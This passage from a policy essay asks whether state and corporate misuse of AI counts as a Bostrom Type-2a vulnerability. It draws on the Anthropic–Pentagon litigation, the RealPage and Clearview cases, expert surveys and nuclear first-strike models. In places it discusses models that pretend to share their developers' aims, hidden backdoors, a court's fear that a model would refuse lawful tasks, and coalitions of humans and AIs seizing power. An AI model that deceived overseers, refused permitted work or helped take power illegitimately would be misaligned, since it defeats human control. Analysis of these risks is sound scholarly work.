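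A vendor's limits are also a weak safeguard because they bind only that vendor's customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement included two principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Department already reflected both in law and policy. In a memo to his staff that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal. If both promises ruled out only unlawful use, they would give less protection than Anthropic's terms where the law has gaps.

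### What the courts decided

Two courts have reached opposite results, largely because the statutes before them treat motive differently. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, hearing a separate challenge to the designation under the other statute, refused to do the same. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the appeals court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Department gets vital technology during a war.

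In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously" add unwanted functions to it. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic could not reach a model once the Department had deployed it, and the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still telling Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. As MeriTalk notes, Lin left the Department free to choose another vendor.

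The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the test under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Department considered lawful and necessary.

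Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two pieces of evidence behind this. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had supposedly objected that a military operation would violate its terms. Lin had examined what appear to be the same incidents and given them much less weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem promptly. The objection to the operation was a remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 act required malicious intent as well.

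Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable to be trusted with weapons, and two of the judges suggested that the same unpredictability could justify the Department in not trusting Claude at all.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted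 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because the circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The request was still pending in late November. Lin's judgment blocked one designation, but the other remained in force, so the Department could keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The appeal ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would be a misuse of AI.

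### "Authoritarian abuse" as a separate category

Anthropic's seven founders list four broad categories of AI risk in a letter at the front of the prospectus for its share offering, which the company first published on 26 October and amended on 17 November. According to Freedom Bunker, the categories are misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and "authoritarian abuse". The founders warn that authoritarian governments may use AI to deepen repression and make themselves much harder to remove.

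The founders therefore treat repression as a separate category alongside misuse, not as a type of misuse. This makes some sense given how the prospectus describes misuse. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company refers to misuse "by those who wish to do harm" and gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. That wording best fits people whose goal is harm. A ruler who jails critics to stay in power is using harm as a means, and might not think the description applies to him.

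Misuse and authoritarian abuse can also need different remedies. Anthropic says it guards against misuse with strict guardrails and programmes that limit access to trusted users. These measures do little about a government that runs the model on its own systems, where Anthropic cannot see the requests. The founders' answer to authoritarian abuse is a commitment to work with free societies as a counterweight.

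That answer assumes that the abuser is abroad. Alex Randall, a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, objected in the magazine UnHerd that the danger is not confined to foreign dictatorships. Anthropic's own conduct supports him. It had spent most of the year in a dispute with an elected government over domestic surveillance, and it acknowledges in the prospectus that holding to its limits cost it revenue. The word "authoritarian" describes a kind of regime, but mass surveillance by a democracy could affect people in many of the same ways.

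### Two companies

Unlike governments, companies cannot pass laws to make their conduct legal, so courts and regulators have made more findings about them. The RealPage and Clearview AI cases show how far such findings can settle a question of intent.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that landlords who should have been competing for tenants gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that its software used the combined data to recommend what each should charge. The Department quoted a RealPage executive as saying it was better for all landlords to succeed than to compete in a way that held the industry down. RealPage denied breaking the law and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

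In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement. RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check that the company complied. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the Department no penalty.

Whether this was misuse depends on how the software made money for landlords. If it pushed rents above what competition would have allowed, tenants paid for the landlords' gain. The plan would then have depended on harming tenants, so on the Department's account RealPage was using harm as a means. If the software earned more by filling empty flats sooner, tenants need not have lost anything. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected buildings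 about 70 dollars a month on average. But RealPage settled with the Department, so no trial tested the Department's account of what the company was trying to do.

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Police officers can upload a picture of an unknown person and get matching photographs with links to where they appeared. In February 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that this was illegal mass surveillance, and that it put millions of people who would never be suspected of a crime into a permanent police line-up. Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that it didn't need anyone's consent.

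Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022. The Dutch data protection authority fined it another 30.5 million euros in September 2024. By then, its database held more than 30 billion photographs. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the European Union and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. A British tribunal cancelled a fine of about 7.5 million pounds in 2023, ruling that Clearview's service to foreign law enforcement was outside the regulator's jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025.

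In the United States, Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company because Clearview did not have the money to pay them outright. The stake was then worth an estimated 52 million dollars, and the people who sued gain if the company does well.

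Clearview could hardly plead neglect after the Canadian findings, because it knew what the regulators objected to and kept expanding the database. If losing control over one's own face is a harm, the product depends on that harm, since a search engine limited to people who agreed to be in it would be of little use to the police. But Clearview does not accept that searching public photographs is a harm, and it points to crimes its customers have solved. The dispute is therefore mostly about what counts as harm, and evidence about the company's state of mind would not resolve it.

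Neither RealPage nor Clearview fits neatly into Critch and Russell's category of "wilful indifference", though it seems made for such cases. A company is indifferent, in the usual sense, if it would make its money with or without the harm and can't be bothered to prevent it. RealPage, if the Department was right, profited from the harm itself. Clearview denies that there is any harm. Critch and Russell's own example, a company that wins users through the problems they cause one another, is also an awkward fit. Once its managers understand this and carry on, the harm has become part of how they win customers. The label describes how such a company drifts into doing harm better than it describes what the company does after its managers understand.

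The authorities mostly avoided these questions. Privacy regulators ask whether a company had a legal ground for using people's data, and civil antitrust cases depend largely on how an arrangement affects competition. Like the D.C. Circuit, these authorities can act on what a company does without proving why it does it. This makes their decisions easier to reach, but a ruling against a company seldom proves misuse under a definition that depends on intent.

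### Objections to the labels

Some AI researchers object to dividing harms into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) writes about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. He argues that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, and so excuses people who should have known better and often did. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he adds in the discussion below the post. When accident and misuse are the only categories, people tend to class foreseen harm and neglect as accidents, which makes them look more innocent than they are.

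Several researchers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which everyone calls accidents even though many people blame Boeing for them. He thought the label "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes cited President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, which assigned plenty of blame. Newcomers tend to assume that a warning about AI catastrophe must be about villains, and Byrnes found the distinction useful for explaining to them that the people who switch on a disastrous system might not want the disaster.

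Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point, but argued that people who say "accident" often reason as if the harm had been unforeseeable. The commenter Olivier Coutu supported him, saying that road safety specialists are abandoning the word for that reason. Someone suggested "recklessness" instead, but Rob Bensinger replied that AI researchers who didn't feel reckless would think the warning didn't apply to them.

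The replies show that "accident" can carry blame, but dividing harms into only accidents and misuse still leaves no clear place for negligence. Seb Farquhar noted in the same discussion that negligent but unintended harm would fall between the two. Krueger also asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or only that they could have predicted it. Most of the disagreement disappears once people say which they mean. A police force that skips its tests and jails innocent people has neglected its duty, and calling this an accident or a misuse adds little.

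Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes dropping a different distinction, between misuse and misalignment. In this talk, based on his research at OpenAI, he argues that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling it to act on its own, and that what follows will look much the same as if the system had chosen a harmful aim itself. The defences also overlap, since engineers can use similar tools to watch for dangerous behaviour by users and by AI systems, and detecting a hidden backdoor in a model resembles detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

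Ngo would rather classify threats by who is involved and how powerful they are. He defines a "misaligned coalition" as a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge. He uses biological weapons to show why the size of the group matters. People worried about terrorists want to restrict open models, which anyone can download. But a military that builds such weapons will have AI anyway, so people worried about states might want more open models to help everyone else defend themselves.

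His point about size is consistent with Bostrom's emphasis on how many actors have the means. The claim that the defences overlap holds less well for states. A developer can monitor an ordinary customer, but Anthropic could not see what the Department of War did with Claude. A government that wants to catch its AI systems misbehaving has good reason to monitor them, but much less reason to let anyone monitor its officials.

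Solving misalignment would not solve misuse and could make it worse. Bensinger raised this in the discussion of Krueger's post, where he considered the risk of global totalitarianism in a world that had solved the alignment problem to be small but not negligible. A dictator with an obedient AI system is more dangerous than one whose system keeps working against him. But Bensinger would still classify a would-be dictator's failure to align his AI as an accident, since his intentions hardly matter if he cannot control the system.

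Ngo's category also leaves out harm that involves no grab for power, such as inflated rents. Someone must still decide which uses of power are "illegitimate". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the armed forces, while Amodei warned that governments, including democratic ones, could turn AI against their own citizens. Each could have called the other's plans an illegitimate use of power, and both would have claimed to be defending democracy.

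## How far such misuse meets the conditions of a Type-2a vulnerability

To decide whether a situation is a Type-2a vulnerability, nobody has to prove what anyone intended. It is enough to know what powerful actors can do and what incentives they face. The usual argument for putting state and corporate misuse of AI in this class has three premises:

1. The actors are few and powerful.
2. They have incentives to misuse AI.
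3. They are able to devastate civilization.

The conclusion that the actors' misuse of AI is a Type-2a vulnerability doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. Under Bostrom's definition, the actors must have incentives to use the very ability that would devastate civilization. For example, a nuclear-armed government that uses face recognition against dissidents is powerful, has a reason to watch them, and could devastate civilization with its missiles. But its reason for watching dissidents gives it no reason to launch the missiles. The argument works only if the second premise is that the actors have incentives to take the action that would devastate civilization.

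The first premise, that the actors are powerful, is easy to grant for states, and Bostrom sets no maximum number of such actors. Companies vary more. One that trains the most advanced AI systems might qualify. Clearview AI would not, since it lacked the money to settle a lawsuit and gave a stake in the company instead, though some of the governments that have used its searches would count as powerful.

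States also have many ordinary incentives to misuse AI. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, points out that AI increases the benefit of building surveillance systems. But this does not give states an incentive to cause devastation.

It is less clear how strong the incentive must be. A Type-1 vulnerability makes devastation "extremely likely", but Bostrom's definition of Type-2a requires only that powerful actors "face incentives". Read literally, the definition would include even weak incentives. He probably means stronger ones, since he says elsewhere that the incentives would encourage a wide range of normally motivated actors to go ahead. His "safe first strike" example shows how an incentive can become that strong.

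### When a first strike pays

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and the leader of one wants only to keep his country's expected losses low. His country would lose 100 if it were struck first, and the same if it struck first and suffered retaliation. If q is the chance that the rival strikes first, waiting has an expected loss of 100q. If r is the chance that the rival retaliates after being struck, striking has an expected loss of 100r. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when r is below q.

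| Chance the rival strikes first (q) | Chance the rival retaliates (r) | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 95 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | Strike |

The leader fears an attack equally in both rows, which differ only in the rival's ability to retaliate. A country can retaliate with weapons that survive the attack, or launch on warning before the attack arrives. r is low only if both methods fail. This is why Bostrom imagines submarines that are easy to track, warheads so fragile that a fairly distant explosion would destroy them, and missile launches that are hard to detect.

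The rival can do the same calculation, and this makes the crisis worse. Suppose r is 0.05 for both sides, and each thinks there is a 4% chance that the other will strike. The expected loss is 4 from waiting and 5 from striking, so both wait. But each side knows that the other will strike once its own estimate passes 5%. If one leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's estimate has already passed 5%, his own q is at least 10%. His expected loss from waiting is then at least 10, so he should strike. The rival can foresee this, which gives it more reason to strike too.

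Both estimates can rise towards certainty in this way even though neither side wants a war. With r at 0.95, the same doubts would do no harm, because a leader would do better to strike only if more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. The economist Thomas Schelling called a crisis stable if neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to.

Cold War planning changed in roughly the way the model predicts. American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis before both superpowers acquired reasonably secure second-strike forces in the mid-1960s. But some ways of protecting a force caused new problems. A country with enough missiles in hardened silos could be sure that some would survive an attack, but a force that large might also be able to destroy the rival's missiles, which would lower r for its owner and frighten the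 rival.

But a low r doesn't always lead to war. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. If he was right, the Soviet ability to retaliate was weaker than most people believed, yet the United States did not attack.

Some effects that the model leaves out could explain this. Even a successful strike would spread fallout over allies and probably cause a worldwide depression. If such effects added 20 to the attacker's losses whatever the rival did, the loss from striking would be 25 when r is 0.05, and striking would be worthwhile only if q were above 25%. The relationship between the two countries also matters. Bostrom says that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, which in the model means that q is close to zero.

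An attacker might also gain from conquest. If that gain were worth 10, a strike with r at 0.05 would leave the attacker 5 better off on average, so it would have reason to strike even if the rival were certain not to attack. Bostrom imagines that new manufacturing or energy technology might make physical resources more valuable, and so worth fighting for. Some scholars of international relations think conquest has become much less profitable in the post-industrial era, and that this has helped keep the peace.

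Experts disagree about how close the Cold War came to a nuclear war. Bostrom cites Lundgren's estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50% chance of avoiding one. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. So experts have no agreed measure of how often leaders act on this kind of incentive.

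AI could lower r by helping states find one another's hidden weapons, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of structural risk. This is probably the clearest way state use of AI could create a Type-2a vulnerability. But a government that tracks enemy submarines may only want to defend itself, so this use of AI may not be misuse.

### Whether surveillance and influence campaigns are severe enough

Most surveillance and influence campaigns do not satisfy the third premise, just as they do not meet the Type-1 condition of destructiveness. A government that used surveillance to imprison ten million people would commit an enormous crime, but its victims would be about 0.12% of the world's population, and Bostrom's threshold is 15%. His economic threshold is no easier to reach. China's economy kept growing while the government built one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world.

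A regime could use surveillance to help it kill people, as in Bostrom's special case of rulers who kill their own populations. India and China, the two most populous countries, have about 1.4 billion people each. Either government would have to kill more than four-fifths of its people to reach the threshold alone, so Bostrom describes several regimes reaching it together.

Today such killing would usually backfire on the ruler by causing revolts and crashing the economy. Bostrom suggests that AI could remove both restraints, if a centralized AI police force could put down any revolt and robots could easily replace the dead workers. But the same technology would weaken the motive. A ruler with an unbeatable police force could stay in power without mass killing, and an automated economy might be rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living for a small share of its income.

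This reassurance applies only to rulers who want power and wealth. A ruler who hated a minority would still have a reason to kill its members, and an AI police force would make the killing easier. But only a fairly unusual ruler would use the technology for mass killing, which counts against calling the case Type-2a, because that category depends on incentives that would move ordinary leaders.

Surveillance and influence campaigns can also contribute to a catastrophe they could not cause alone. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes how cheap AI-written misinformation could make people distrust what they read online, making it harder to coordinate a response to a global crisis. False information could also turn a nuclear crisis into a nuclear strike. Suppose a forged report raises a leader's estimate of q from 4% to 6%. This gives him a reason to strike if r is 0.05, but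 makes no difference to his decision if r is 0.95. The influence campaign is dangerous in the first case because the weapons had already made the world vulnerable.

Surveillance might contribute to devastation more slowly. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Better surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that stronger control at home would make conflict between states worse, in which case war would again cause the devastation.

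### Three readings of "devastation"

Whether repression can ever count as Type-2a depends on what "devastation" includes. The strict reading keeps Bostrom's threshold of deaths or lost output.

Bostrom also describes an existential-risk version of his hypothesis, which replaces devastation with the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent loss of its future potential. This version can include outcomes in which nobody dies. For example, he says stopping all technological development might be an existential catastrophe in itself, because civilization would stagnate permanently. A world dictatorship that could never fall might qualify for similar reasons. He warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

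A loose reading of the conditions for a Type-2a vulnerability considers only who acts and why, not how much harm they do. Under that reading, any serious wrong that a few powerful actors have ordinary incentives to commit would count.

| Harm | Strict threshold | Existential-risk version | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| States release a pathogen that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they had an ordinary incentive |
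| A nuclear war kills two billion people, and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | Yes |
| A permanent world dictatorship takes over without mass killing | Probably not | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential | Yes |
| One government uses AI to jail thousands of critics | No | No | Yes |
| A foreign influence campaign changes an election result | No | No | Yes |

The strict reading and the existential-risk version each cover some harms that the other leaves out. The world dictatorship is the hardest case for the strict reading, whose threshold covers any "destructive event" at least as bad as the deaths or economic losses Bostrom specifies. A gradual, bloodless takeover is not obviously a destructive event, and both of his measures are about physical or economic destruction. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than two billion deaths could still argue that it meets the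 threshold.

Under the existential-risk version, the regime must also be permanent, or nearly so. Past dictators have died, lost wars or fallen to rivals, however secure they seemed. AI that only made a regime crueller or harder to overthrow for a few decades would not meet this condition. A dictatorship in one country would not usually qualify even if it lasted, because the rest of the world could still have a good future.

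The loose reading, by contrast, includes far too much. The secret police of the 1950s had power and ordinary motives, but they worked with paper files and informers. If they count, membership in the class has little to do with technology. A writer who drops the threshold also can't use Bostrom's argument to justify drastic measures such as much more surveillance, because that argument depends on how severe the harm is.

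The loose reading is still useful for thinking about motives, because most rulers respond to threats and rewards, unlike the few people who want to destroy civilization. It would be clearer to say that state repression has the actors and incentives of a Type-2a vulnerability than to call it one.

### How severe experts expect the harm to be

A Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which is an anonymous survey repeated in rounds, gives some idea of how much harm specialists expect. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

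The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once for a world that continues as it is now and once for a world with practical countermeasures.

| Subdomain | Experts claiming knowledge | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as now | Chance of catastrophe, with countermeasures | Named it among their top three concerns |
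|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | 3.44 or lower | above 5% | 5–10% | 22.1% |
| 4.2 Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| 6.1 Centralization of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

The figures for 4.1 are upper limits inferred from its rankings. It was not among the five most severe risks, the fifth of which scored 3.44, or the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with countermeasures. But it came third when all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field especially striking, or may care about things that the severity scale missed.

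An average of about 3.5 falls between "substantial" and "severe". On the scale for deaths, substantial harm meant 1 to 99 deaths and severe harm meant up to a million. On the scales for democracy and privacy, an authoritarian takeover counted as severe, while authoritarian lock-in and a "total surveillance state" counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

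Subdomain 4.2 also covers lone attackers, so its 21% doesn't measure the danger from states alone. Subdomain 6.1 includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen without misuse.

The estimated probability of deaths on a scale closer to Bostrom's is much lower. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. One tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people. This higher threshold explains part of the difference, but the choice of experts may also contribute. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

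### Whether the actors would rather stop

Repression also differs from a first-strike crisis. In the model without any gain from conquest, neither country loses anything if nobody strikes, so both would prefer that outcome, and each might attack only because it fears the other. Bostrom describes this as a collective action problem, in which states have strong incentives to use a weapon even though all would be better off if none did.

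A ruler who represses his own people may want to do so whatever other states do, because repression quiets his critics. He would have the same reason to keep his secret police even if every other government dismantled theirs.

This means that the reasoning about a first strike doesn't apply to repression. If two nuclear rivals could verify that neither was preparing to attack, q would fall and the motive for striking would weaken. A similar assurance between two dictators would leave each with the same domestic opponents. Repression can still count as Type-2a, since the definition mentions only ability and incentives. Bostrom includes regimes that kill their own people for power or resources, and he also imagines a nuclear attack for economic gain.

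Whether such misuse meets the conditions also depends on whose preferences one counts. In a first-strike crisis, the leaders and the people on both sides would be better off if nobody attacked. Under repression, the people who most want it to stop usually have the least power to stop it. Repressive governments might cooperate well, for example by sharing surveillance technology or returning each other's exiles, and their citizens would be worse off as a result.

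Many real cases involve both kinds of motive. A government might run influence campaigns abroad because its rivals do, and be glad if everyone stopped, but it might also want a friendly party to win a foreign election. A government that watches its citizens may fear foreign agents, domestic opponents or both. One test is whether the government would stop if it were sure its rivals had. If so, the case resembles a first-strike crisis or an arms race. Otherwise, better relations with other states would probably do little to help the people under surveillance.

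### Where companies fit

The race to build machine superintelligence that Bostrom describes, in which a leading developer may be overtaken if it waits until its system is safe, is the company case that best fits Type-2a.

Suppose a disaster would do the leading company 100 units of harm, and losing its lead would do it 20. If the company releases its system now, there is a 10% chance that the system causes a disaster. If it waits, a less careful rival will release a system with a 15% chance. The leader's expected harm is 10 if it releases now and 35 if it waits, with 15 coming from the risk of disaster and 20 from losing the lead. If both companies could agree to wait until the risk had fallen to 1%, the leader's expected harm would be 1.

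Without an agreement, the leader should release its system even if it cares only about preventing a disaster, since a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 15% chance. The companies are in much the same position as the two nuclear powers, because both companies would prefer that neither released an unsafe system. The numbers are invented, and a real company might overestimate how careless its rival was, which would give it an excuse to release its own system.

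Everyone else would face the 10% risk too, although most people have no say in the decision and no lead to protect. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and Bostrom calls this kind a risk externality. It makes companies take more risk than is good for the world, even when they have no rival. Suppose a company would gain 20 from a release and lose 100 in a disaster. If it counted only its own losses, it would accept almost a 20% chance of disaster, whether the disaster killed a thousand people or a billion.

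This race meets the repaired second premise, because the companies have an incentive to take an action that might devastate civilization. The third premise is harder to establish, because it requires an AI system powerful enough to cause that much harm, and Bostrom says only that such a race could arise. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study took a related danger seriously. They gave an average severity of 3.49 to "competitive dynamics", which covers AI developers and states that race to deploy systems and so release unsafe ones. They put the chance of catastrophe from it at 16.6% if things carried on as now, and 7% with countermeasures.

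An unsafe race is not misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, because nobody is trying to achieve a harmful outcome. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* discusses similar stories of AI takeover, in which competent people without bad motives gradually hand control to AI systems because they see no other way to stay competitive. Calling such a catastrophe misuse would suggest looking for a villain who might not exist.

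Smaller harms by many companies look more like Type-2b, in which no single actor can cause the devastation. Thousands of firms might each collect a little more personal data than they should because their competitors do. Bostrom suggests that saving perhaps less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's people into an action whose combined effect would devastate civilization. Firms in a competitive market might need even less encouragement, since a firm that holds back can lose customers to its competitors.

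Lost privacy and inflated rents can harm hundreds of millions of people without causing the devastation that Type-2b requires. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that AI may give large producers a bigger advantage and so lead to monopolies. If only two or three of the thousands of data companies survived, they might be powerful enough to count as Type-2a actors, but they would still need a way to devastate civilization and a reason to use it.

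## AI in state weapons programmes and cyber operations

Weapons programmes fit the definition of a Type-2a vulnerability better than any other state use of AI, because a few governments already own weapons that could devastate civilization. Fear of retaliation strongly discourages them from using these weapons. AI could weaken that fear by finding a rival's hidden nuclear forces. It could also change a government's incentives by making autonomous weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers, or by making a secret chemical or biological programme easier to run.

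In weapons programmes and cyber operations, AI might give a state a new ability, make something it could already do cheaper or easier, or give it a stronger incentive to attack. For states that already have large nuclear arsenals, the incentive to attack matters most.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, usually in concrete silos, or by hiding them on submarines and trucks. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining both methods. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.) More accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors can find hidden launchers. Faster data processing makes the sensors more useful by helping to locate launchers before they move.

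In an earlier article, they warned that the United States could "conceivably" disarm the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China with a first strike, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars. Their later evidence comes from geospatial analysis and unclassified models, which can test whether a strike is physically feasible but not how well secret sensors work in practice. They conclude that the United States should get better at attacking enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own arsenal. If it followed this advice, Russia and China would have more reason to fear a first strike.

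Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are more sceptical that AI will make such a strike possible. In a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, they say an attacker could take away a rival's second-strike capability by destroying the whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles. Most of the argument about AI concerns destroying the arsenal, and submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy.

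The area to search for submarines covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar hardly works under water, so navies mostly listen for them, but the sea distorts sound and commercial shipping is making the water noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

AI could help find missile submarines by combining weak signals that human analysts would miss, from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. Winter-Levy accepts this but expects the results to remain a matter of probability. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and most have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. The submarines' owner would also respond, for example by jamming the sensors or using decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile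 submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

An attacker also has to destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. To cut the chance of retaliation to 5%, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance of destroying each submarine. Against 100 mobile launchers, it would need about a 99.95% chance for each.

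These numbers, which make gradual improvements in tracking look fairly harmless, hold only if the chance of finding each submarine is independent of the others. If a single breakthrough in sensing revealed every submarine, the attacker would find either all of them or none. A 95% chance that the breakthrough worked would then cut the chance of retaliation to 5%. The attacker would still have to trust a system never tried in a real attack. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

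Mobile launchers are probably easier to find than submarines, because radar works much better above ground than under water. Russia and China both carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move often and can hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes a growing ability in the United States and elsewhere to attack mobile nuclear forces.

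A disarming strike would require more than finding the trucks. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article, warns that AI could make such a strike possible, but also lists what the attacker would have to do simultaneously: prevent the victim from launching on warning, track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes, and find the mobile launchers, which their owner can disperse in a crisis. AI could also make each of these tasks harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception more than detection, and so act as a "fog of war machine".

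Countermeasures take time, which could be a problem if AI speeds up research. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that such long timescales might make it impossible to stay ahead of an adversary that keeps finding new ways to defeat the system. A navy could probably deploy new decoys and jammers much faster than new submarines, but it would have to know what kind of sensor to fool.

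Winter-Levy concedes that a temporary advantage is possible, like the one the US Navy had over Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. Lalwani thinks very rapid progress in AI could change the calculation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post on that scenario, concludes more cautiously that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

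### When the fear is enough

AI could strengthen the incentive for nuclear war before it gives anyone a new ability, because a government can act on fear of a disarming strike even if its rival could not carry one out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. For example, a country that wrongly believed AI had exposed its submarines would have more reason to strike first.

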